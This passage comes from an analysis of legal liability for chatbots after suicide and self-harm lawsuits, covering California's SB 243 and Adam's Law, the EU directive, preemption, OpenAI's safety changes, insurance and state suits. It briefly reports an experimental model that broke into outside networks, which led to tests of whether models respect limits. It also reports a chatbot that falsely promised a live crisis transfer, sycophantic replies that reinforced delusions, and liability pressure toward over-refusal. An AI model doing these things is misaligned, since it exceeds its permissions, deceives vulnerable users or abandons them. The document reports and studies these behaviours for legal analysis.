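4. The injured person belonged to the group it was meant to protect.

A suicidal Californian whose chatbot never mentioned a crisis line would easily meet the first, third and fourth conditions. Causation would still be hard to prove, as it is in the existing suits. The company could also rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

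Complying with a statute, on the other hand, usually does not defeat a design claim. A statute sets a minimum for a whole industry, and a company may know about a danger that lawmakers did not consider. SB 243 expressly provides that its duties don't relieve an operator of any duties under other laws. The AI LEAD Act similarly treats a violation of a safety statute as proof of a defect, but compliance only as something the court may consider.

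Some states give compliance more weight. Florida presumes that a product is not defective if the feature at issue met relevant federal or state safety rules. Texas has a similar presumption, but only for mandatory federal standards. Plaintiffs can rebut both presumptions.

### Adam's Law and other state laws

California has already gone beyond SB 243. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The state Senate had passed an earlier version 39 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

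GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. They cover nearly every safeguard at issue in the lawsuits:

- **Time.** By default, a child can chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day.
- **Memory.** By default, the chatbot can't use a child's earlier conversations in later ones, with some exceptions, and only a linked parent can change the setting.
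- **Crisis handoff.** If a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a linked parent or offer a streamlined, direct connection to a crisis line.
- **Sycophancy.** Operators must take reasonable measures against flattery "disproportionate to the context".
- **Isolation.** They must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns.

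An operator must either determine users' ages, starting with data from the device's operating system or app store, or apply the protections for children to every user. This closes much of the gap in SB 243, whose duties applied only if the operator knew that a user was a minor.

Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text lets operators offer a direct connection to a crisis line instead. A teenager who has not linked a parent's account could therefore be in serious danger without their family hearing about it.

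The law also deals with refusals that weaken over long conversations. An operator may not turn on memory by default for users aged 16 and 17 unless it has controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures. These controls can include limits on long conversations. The provision shows that lawmakers accepted the Raines' account of the problem, but neither it nor OpenAI's support for the law in 2026 shows that the company could have solved the problem in early 2025.

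Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three-hour reminder, and that change appears to take effect on January 1, 2027. The replacement duties begin six months later, so California may have no reminder requirement for minors in the first half of 2027.

Another California bill, AB 1988, took up the Raines' proposal to interrupt dangerous conversations. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the April version, which would require a warning, then a compulsory pause and a referral to 988 after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours. Plaintiffs could cite the bill as evidence that some clinicians favor a pause, because its sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, provides crisis care. Zane wrote at least eight goodbyes in 17 minutes and would have triggered the pause if the software had recognized any two of them.

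New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for suicidal users and reminders at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The state attorney general enforces it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 was the first of these laws with protections specifically for minors, and that its right to sue drew attention because of the potential damages. Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker*.

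### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from December 9, which still appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a chatbot company can't rely on those rules for long, because the directive's preamble treats a substantial modification through an update as a new release.

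The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states must pass by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country is late, an injured person there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but injured people's rights may depend for a while on where they live.

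The EU directive's definition of a product includes software, even if the company supplies it free. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that the preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. Under the preamble, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, which rules out OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is only a service. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a business.

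The EU directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, much as *Garcia* distinguished an app from its ideas. In a 2021 case under the old law, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's highest court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company can argue that a harmful reply is also just information. The claimant can answer that the chatbot's software produced the mistake rather than printing it as the newspaper did. No court has decided this question under the new directive.

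Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than "a person is entitled to expect" or falls short of a legal safety requirement. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and whether the product can keep learning. The test resembles the American consumer expectations test and does not require the claimant to prove an alternative design.

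Under the directive, a product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better one exists or comes later. A safer rival would still be useful evidence, but GPT-5's improved scores alone would not prove that GPT-4o was defective.

Under the EU directive, if a manufacturer keeps control of a product after release, courts consider the product's safety up to the moment it leaves that control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a company would have to answer for its chatbot as it was on the day of the harm. The company also can't escape liability by proving that a defect arose after release if the cause was an update, or the lack of one needed for safety. American law has no equally clear rule for software that its maker still controls.

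Under the EU directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can make the company disclose relevant evidence, though courts must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the required evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is "typically consistent" with it.

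The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. This could matter a great deal for language models, because even their developers can't fully explain their replies. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the EU directive, a claimant can recover for "medically recognised damage to psychological health" without a physical injury. A user whose chatbot contributed to a diagnosed psychosis could qualify, while one who became lonelier probably could not. The Illinois bills would cover some emotional harm without a diagnosis.

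**Unknown risks.** A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given scientific knowledge at the time of release or while it controlled the product. It is not enough for the company to show that it didn't know about the defect itself. A company that launched a chatbot in 2027 would struggle to use this defense for refusals that weaken, since researchers measured a related effect in 2024 and OpenAI described the problem publicly in 2025.

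### A hotline message but no handoff

Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot in January 2027. In February, a 16-year-old tells it that she plans to kill herself that night. The app shows a hotline number and the chatbot keeps talking, but nothing connects her to a person. She attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries. Suppose also that Congress has passed the AI LEAD Act as introduced.

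| | AI LEAD Act | SB 243 | California design law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must she prove a safer design? | Yes, at least for negligence | No | No | No |
| What must she show about the chatbot? | Leaving out a live handoff made it not reasonably safe | The company broke a listed duty | The design caused her injury | It was less safe than people are entitled to expect |
| Who must prove causation? | She must | She must | She must | The company must disprove it if the chatbot was defective and the harm was typical |
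| Who must justify the design? | She must show it was unsafe | Nobody | The company | She must show a defect, unless a presumption applies |

Under the AI LEAD Act, she would have to show that the company could have arranged live counselors by January and that a counselor would probably have helped her. The company would stress the cost of staffing and the hotline number it displayed.

SB 243 would probably give her no claim, because giving her the number satisfies the duty to refer her to a crisis service. She would have a stronger claim under ordinary California design law, where the company would have to prove that the benefits of leaving out a live handoff outweighed the risks. Complying with SB 243 would not excuse the company.

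If the same events happened in August 2027, Adam's Law could change the result. Showing the crisis line's number in plain text would probably not count as a streamlined direct connection, but a button that called the line probably would. Neither would provide the live transfer that ChatGPT falsely promised Zane.

In an EU country that had transposed the directive, she could start by asking for the company's tests of different crisis responses. If the records showed the company had rejected a live handoff that worked, they would help her argue that users were entitled to expect one. A suicide attempt is the harm a handoff is meant to prevent, so a court might presume causation. The company could rebut that presumption by showing she had repeatedly refused to speak to a counselor.

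### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state law, but public reports through early December 2026 show no federal statute that does so for chatbot liability. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Such an order can direct federal agencies and influence federal funding, but it can't repeal SB 243 or change who bears the burden of proof in a California court. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise.

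The risk of losing federal funding can still discourage states from passing new laws. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Missouri's broad AI liability bill met resistance because the state could have lost $900 million in federal broadband money. The administration let states go ahead with child protections for companion chatbots, so this pressure threatens bills like those in Illinois more than laws like SB 243.

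In March 2026, the White House proposed a framework for Congress to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). It called for legislation by the end of the year, as Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) explains. A House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A House Democrat's draft would instead make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To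 Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The effect of federal preemption on the lawsuits would depend on the statute's wording. A statute that overrode only laws written for AI could eliminate SB 243 and Adam's Law but leave *Barker* in place, because its rule applies to loaders, cars and chatbots alike. A statute that preempted all state liability for AI developers could end the design claims in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, unless Congress exempted pending suits or gave the families a federal claim instead.

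## OpenAI since 2025: how lawsuits affect the training and testing of models

Companies often change a product long before any verdict, to avoid the next suit or to look better in the current one. OpenAI has changed how it trains and tests ChatGPT many times since Adam Raine's parents sued on August 26, 2025. The lawsuits probably explain some of those changes, but it is hard to tell which, because regulators, journalists and legislators were asking for many of the same things.

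### What OpenAI changed

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Pressure at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Admits that safeguards can weaken in long chats | The Raines sue that day; 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies the day before |
| September 2 | Announces a 120-day safety plan | Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry, September 11 |
| October 14 | Names an advisory council | California enacts SB 243, October 13 |
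| October 27 | Adds mental health tests for new models | The Shamblins sue in early November |
| December 18 | Publishes behavior rules for under-18s | Suzanne Adams's estate sues, December 11 |
| May 14, 2026 | Describes notes that carry warning signs between chats | Jane Doe sues, April 9 |
| August 18 | Launches a teen version of ChatGPT | Florida sues, June 1; Meta settles with the states in August |
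| September 3 | Releases GPT-6 Astra, with teen safety in its training | California enacts Adam's Law, September 10 |

The October 27 change may matter most for future lawsuits. OpenAI already tested new models for their handling of suicide and self-harm. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and emergencies such as psychosis and mania to the baseline tests for future releases. Neither test existed when OpenAI launched the August 15 version of GPT-5, according to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). When OpenAI later ran the emotional reliance test on that version, about half the replies broke the company's rules. OpenAI had studied emotional dependence with MIT months before the launch.

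It's unclear whether a bad score would stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company tests the model without outside filters to check that its behavior meets "our safety bar", but OpenAI did not publish the score a model needs. It was more explicit about a different danger. After an experimental model broke into outside computer networks, OpenAI introduced "blocking" tests of whether a model respects the limits its developers set. A model must pass these tests before wide use inside the company. Plaintiffs should ask whether any mental health test can also block a model, and whether one has ever delayed a launch.

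OpenAI's tests now resemble the facts of the lawsuits more closely. It tested Astra with conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger, as with Adam's last photograph. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an OpenAI safety report from October, includes a mental health test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies.

In October 2025, OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, to make explicit that models should support users' real-world relationships and not affirm delusions. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) later added rules for conversations with teenagers. These rules put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, and call for extra care when a teenager asks the chatbot to keep unsafe behavior secret.

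A jury can use a published rule as a standard. Mathias Habib began expressing suicidal thoughts at 15, about three months after OpenAI published its teen rules, so his parents can compare ChatGPT's replies with those rules. OpenAI can answer that the rules describe how the model is meant to behave and don't promise that it always will.

The clinicians who helped with the October 2025 update wrote ideal replies and rated the model's answers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that individual council members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first. The American Psychological Association reviewed a draft of the teen rules. OpenAI makes the final decisions, so the number of advisers matters less to a plaintiff than what they recommended and which recommendations OpenAI rejected.

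The notes ChatGPT keeps between chats address a gap that several families complain about. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes short factual summaries of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT uses only when a serious risk arises. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and separates them from ordinary memory. It reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long single conversations, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread across several conversations. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores, because a rise from 20% to 30% and one from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, which is useful evidence that this safeguard does little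 to make ChatGPT worse for other users.

### Why the dates can't show what caused the changes

OpenAI began some of the work before the Raines sued. When it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it wrote that it was developing better tests for emotional distress. Its later statements are weaker evidence that the work was independent of the lawsuit, because a company being sued has an obvious reason to make them. OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that its safety work had "already been underway", and in February 2026 it promised to keep improving "independent of any litigation".

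Liability could still be a cause despite the early start. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 and won her main ruling in May 2025. OpenAI's lawyers could see that their company might be sued next.

The lawsuit may have affected the timing of OpenAI's public statements more than what the company built. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, that it had planned to wait until its next major update, but that recent cases made it important to share more now.

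OpenAI also faced pressures other than lawsuits. The *New York Times* had published a long account of Allan Brooks's delusions on August 8. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test chatbots for harm to children. Lawsuits add to these pressures. They generate news stories, and California named a law after Adam Raine. Even a change that OpenAI made only to comply with that law would be partly a result of his parents' suit.

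Anthropic offers a limited comparison. It is not a defendant in the coordinated ChatGPT cases and requires users to be adults, but it has made some of the same changes as OpenAI. It began testing its models for sycophancy in 2022, before releasing one to the public, and by December 2025 it had added a crisis banner and published results for long conversations about suicide.

Independent tests suggest the improvement was broad. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in a mental health crisis. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. Transluce could access the older models only through the interface for software developers, so consumers may have had a different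 experience.

If the suits had affected only the company being sued, OpenAI's models should have improved much more than Anthropic's. But Anthropic also reads the complaints against OpenAI, and may have improved its models to avoid being sued. Internal records, such as an email in which a lawyer asks for a new test because of *Raine*, would be better evidence than any timeline, though attorney-client privilege may keep such an email secret.

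### What liability rewards

Even without proof of what caused past changes, the incentives are fairly clear from what a plaintiff has to do:

1. The plaintiff names a safeguard that the company left out.
2. The plaintiff shows that it was feasible, most easily by pointing to a rival that had it.
3. An expert measures how much it would have reduced the danger.
4. The company, expecting this, looks for safeguards that it can name, date and measure first.

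This gives companies a good reason to test long conversations. The families' experts will test whole conversations, so a company that has tested only single questions will learn about the weakness from those experts.

Lawsuits also encourage companies to match their rivals. After OpenAI launched alerts to parents, a competitor without them had to explain why, and each new adopter makes that harder. But a company can't protect itself just by matching a slow industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tug owners didn't supply them.

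The same incentives can lead a company to choose the wrong safeguard. Suppose one injury in ten leads to a payment of $10 million, so preventing an injury saves the company $1 million on average. Its engineers propose two safeguards that cost $4 million each. Retraining the model would prevent three injuries, but nobody outside the company knows about this option. An alert to parents would prevent only two injuries, but every rival offers one.

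Retraining would save the company $3 million, less than it costs. The alert would save $2 million directly and would also help the company defend other cases. Without it, plaintiffs' lawyers could point to the rivals' alerts and might win 15% of those cases instead of 10%. If there are 40 of them, the company would lose two more, at a cost of $20 million. The company therefore builds the alert and skips the retraining, even though retraining would have prevented more harm.

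### Where those incentives can go wrong

Some evidence suggests that chatbots' visible features have advanced faster than their underlying behavior. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with study tools, break reminders and extra parental notifications. Seven weeks later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk after it failed tests in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Transluce found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models without the app.

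But OpenAI has also made changes that users can't see. It built the teen rules into Astra's post-training, the stage that shapes how a model replies, and reported that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six categories of its under-18 tests. Most of Transluce's tests bypassed the apps, so the improvements in its results also came from the models. OpenAI seems to have at least partly resisted the temptation described in the worked example, though that temptation is real.

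Liability can also encourage developers to train models that refuse too much. The family of someone harmed by a chatbot can sue, while a nurse or novelist who got an unnecessary refusal has no realistic claim. Competition discourages such refusals, since those users can switch to another chatbot. OpenAI reported that Astra was safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests than earlier models, so the problem does not appear in its own tests.

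A more serious danger is that companies will avoid learning about risks, or avoid writing them down. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), Viscusi gave almost 500 mock jurors cases in which a company had or had not weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save. The jurors gave companies no credit for doing the analysis, and often punished them more. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) similarly found that lawyers managing the response to a data breach often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, because the victims might obtain them.

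A chatbot company has a strong reason to keep records, at least in California, where *Barker* requires it to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks. It can't do that without data. If OpenAI decided against a session limit because a trial showed that users in distress went to less safe apps, the record of that trial would be its best evidence. In a negligence case, documented tests help show reasonable care. They can also help a company avoid punitive damages by showing that it acted on what it found. A record is dangerous when it shows a serious risk, a cheap fix and no decision. The company can avoid that by following each bad result with a fix or a written reason for not making one.

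Some companies may respond to lawsuits by leaving users without support. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors removed its legal risk from those users, but also took away any comfort they got from the app. OpenAI has so far kept teenagers and people in distress as users. A small developer with less money for lawyers might tell its model to end any conversation about suicide. The person could then have nobody to talk to, and their family would struggle to prove that ending the conversation caused any harm.

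Finally, lawsuits direct attention to harms that have an identifiable victim. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week, the same share that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A user who slowly stops seeing friends is much less likely to find a lawyer than the parents of a child who died. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that most tests had concentrated on emergencies, and introduces a broader one that OpenAI built with more than 80 licensed experts. That test and the one for emotional reliance show that developers can measure less dramatic harms, but liability gives them little reason to do so.

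### Did liability make other products safer?

Lawsuits have a mixed record of improving safety in other industries. Anesthesia is one of the most encouraging examples. Expensive malpractice claims in the 1980s led American anesthesiologists to study past claims, find common causes of death, and adopt standards for monitoring patients' oxygen and breathing. Deaths fell, though better monitors arrived at about the same time. The claims helped because doctors pooled them and studied them together, which chatbot companies can't easily do if they settle confidentially.

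Small aircraft are a counterexample to the idea that liability reduces accidents. In 1994 Congress ended most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents then became less common, probably because owners and pilots took more care once they could no longer expect to recover damages from the manufacturer. That finding doesn't transfer well to chatbots, because a pilot can inspect an engine more carefully, but a teenager in crisis can't be expected to guard against a flaw in a language model.

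Liability can drive suppliers away, as it did with medical implants. After patients sued DuPont over failed jaw implants that contained its material, large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents for implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. The suppliers had earned little from implants and faced large claims. A developer that rents its model to a small mental health app is in a similar position, and might decide that the revenue isn't worth the risk.

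In 1994, a federal rule began requiring child-resistant mechanisms, the safeguard at issue in *Hernandez v. Tokai*, on most disposable cigarette lighters. Smith, Greene and Singh (2002) estimated that the rule reduced fires started by children under five by 58%. Unlike a lawsuit, the rule covered every maker at once and didn't require anyone to prove what one child would have done with a different lighter.

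*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) concluded that regulation and the fear of losing customers often give companies enough incentive to make widely sold products safe, and that lawsuits are an expensive way to add more. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) replied that the evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion, and that the law also exists to give injured people a remedy. The case for liability seems stronger for chatbots than for most of the products in these studies, because regulation is new and users can't easily see how a model behaves after 300 messages.

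### Insurance

Insurance affects these incentives because an insurer may pay for the harm and can demand safeguards before agreeing to cover it. Many insurers are instead trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted an even broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

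The largest developers can absorb some losses themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the amount. It also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Divided among the 33 coordinated cases, $300 million would be about $9 million each, if the policies covered them at all. California does not let companies insure against punitive damages, so OpenAI would have to pay any awarded for malice with its own money.

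A small companion-app company whose insurance excludes AI would have to pay all the costs of a lawsuit itself, and might close before a family could collect. Some specialist insurers sell AI cover. Armilla, for example, assesses a model and offers policies that pay if the model later performs much worse. These policies reward careful testing, but they mainly protect businesses that rely on AI tools, not people injured by chatbots. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff have argued that cyber insurers did little to improve their customers' security, partly because they lacked good data on which precautions worked.

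### Product liability, free speech or regulation

Sharkey favors product liability partly because lawsuits reveal information about new risks that regulators can use. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) goes further. He would make developers strictly liable for some harms and allow punitive damages without proof of malice, so that companies would also pay for creating risks of harms too large for them to compensate. His proposal is about catastrophes, but it rests on the same idea that the company choosing the safeguards should bear the cost of leaving one out.

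Scholars concerned about speech object that a jury sees only the conversation that ended badly. Bambauer (2023), in *Negligent AI Speech*, points out that courts have traditionally been reluctant to award damages for careless words, since people often give one another bad advice. If juries in every state can decide what a chatbot should have said, a company's safest course is to have it say less. This objection is much stronger against a verdict that a model should have been less agreeable than against one that it should not have helped a teenager plan a suicide.

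In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works better for risks that companies understand better than the government does, and that regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it causes or when victims are unlikely to sue. These criteria favor liability for OpenAI, which knows far more about its models than any agency does and can pay large awards. The case for regulation is stronger for companies like Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and for harms like gradually increasing loneliness, which people rarely sue over.

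Ball (2025) proposes a compromise in which private bodies would certify AI developers' safety practices and certified companies would be protected from many lawsuits. This would give developers clearer rules, but certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to be lenient. The legal protection would also prevent many suits of the kind that first brought these harms to public attention.

### Eight states sue over what OpenAI said

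On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it, and that it misled them about ChatGPT's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they seek civil penalties, damages and orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

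The states' suits rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which generally prohibit misleading customers. A state can therefore win without showing that a safer design was available or would have saved a particular person. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation for deceptive practices, and it also claims strict liability and negligence (PPC Land, 2026).

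Deception claims and design claims give OpenAI different incentives. It could respond to a deception claim by making ChatGPT safer or by promising less. Publishing a poor test result helps OpenAI answer a charge that it hid the risk, but also gives a bereaved family proof that it knew about the risk. Its August 2025 admission about long conversations has both effects. Only fixing the weakness and publishing the evidence would help OpenAI in both kinds of case.

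The states had other reasons to be concerned about OpenAI. On August 3, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about the experimental model that broke into outside networks. They included the attorneys general of six of the eight states that later sued. Some of the suits also seek limits on self-improving AI, which are unrelated to crisis lines or teenagers. Fortune (2026) reported that several states had already subpoenaed OpenAI about user safety by June, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors' questions about legal risk may have added to the pressure.

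OpenAI responded to the eight suits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, who it said spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. That average is a poor guide to the few who spend hours on it. The company also called for policies that cover the whole industry and "not just one company". *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Meta, after agreeing to new child safety measures in a settlement with the states, quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. If OpenAI settled on similar terms, it would have the same reason to want its rivals to follow. Each rival that did would make it harder for the rest to call the safeguards unreasonable.
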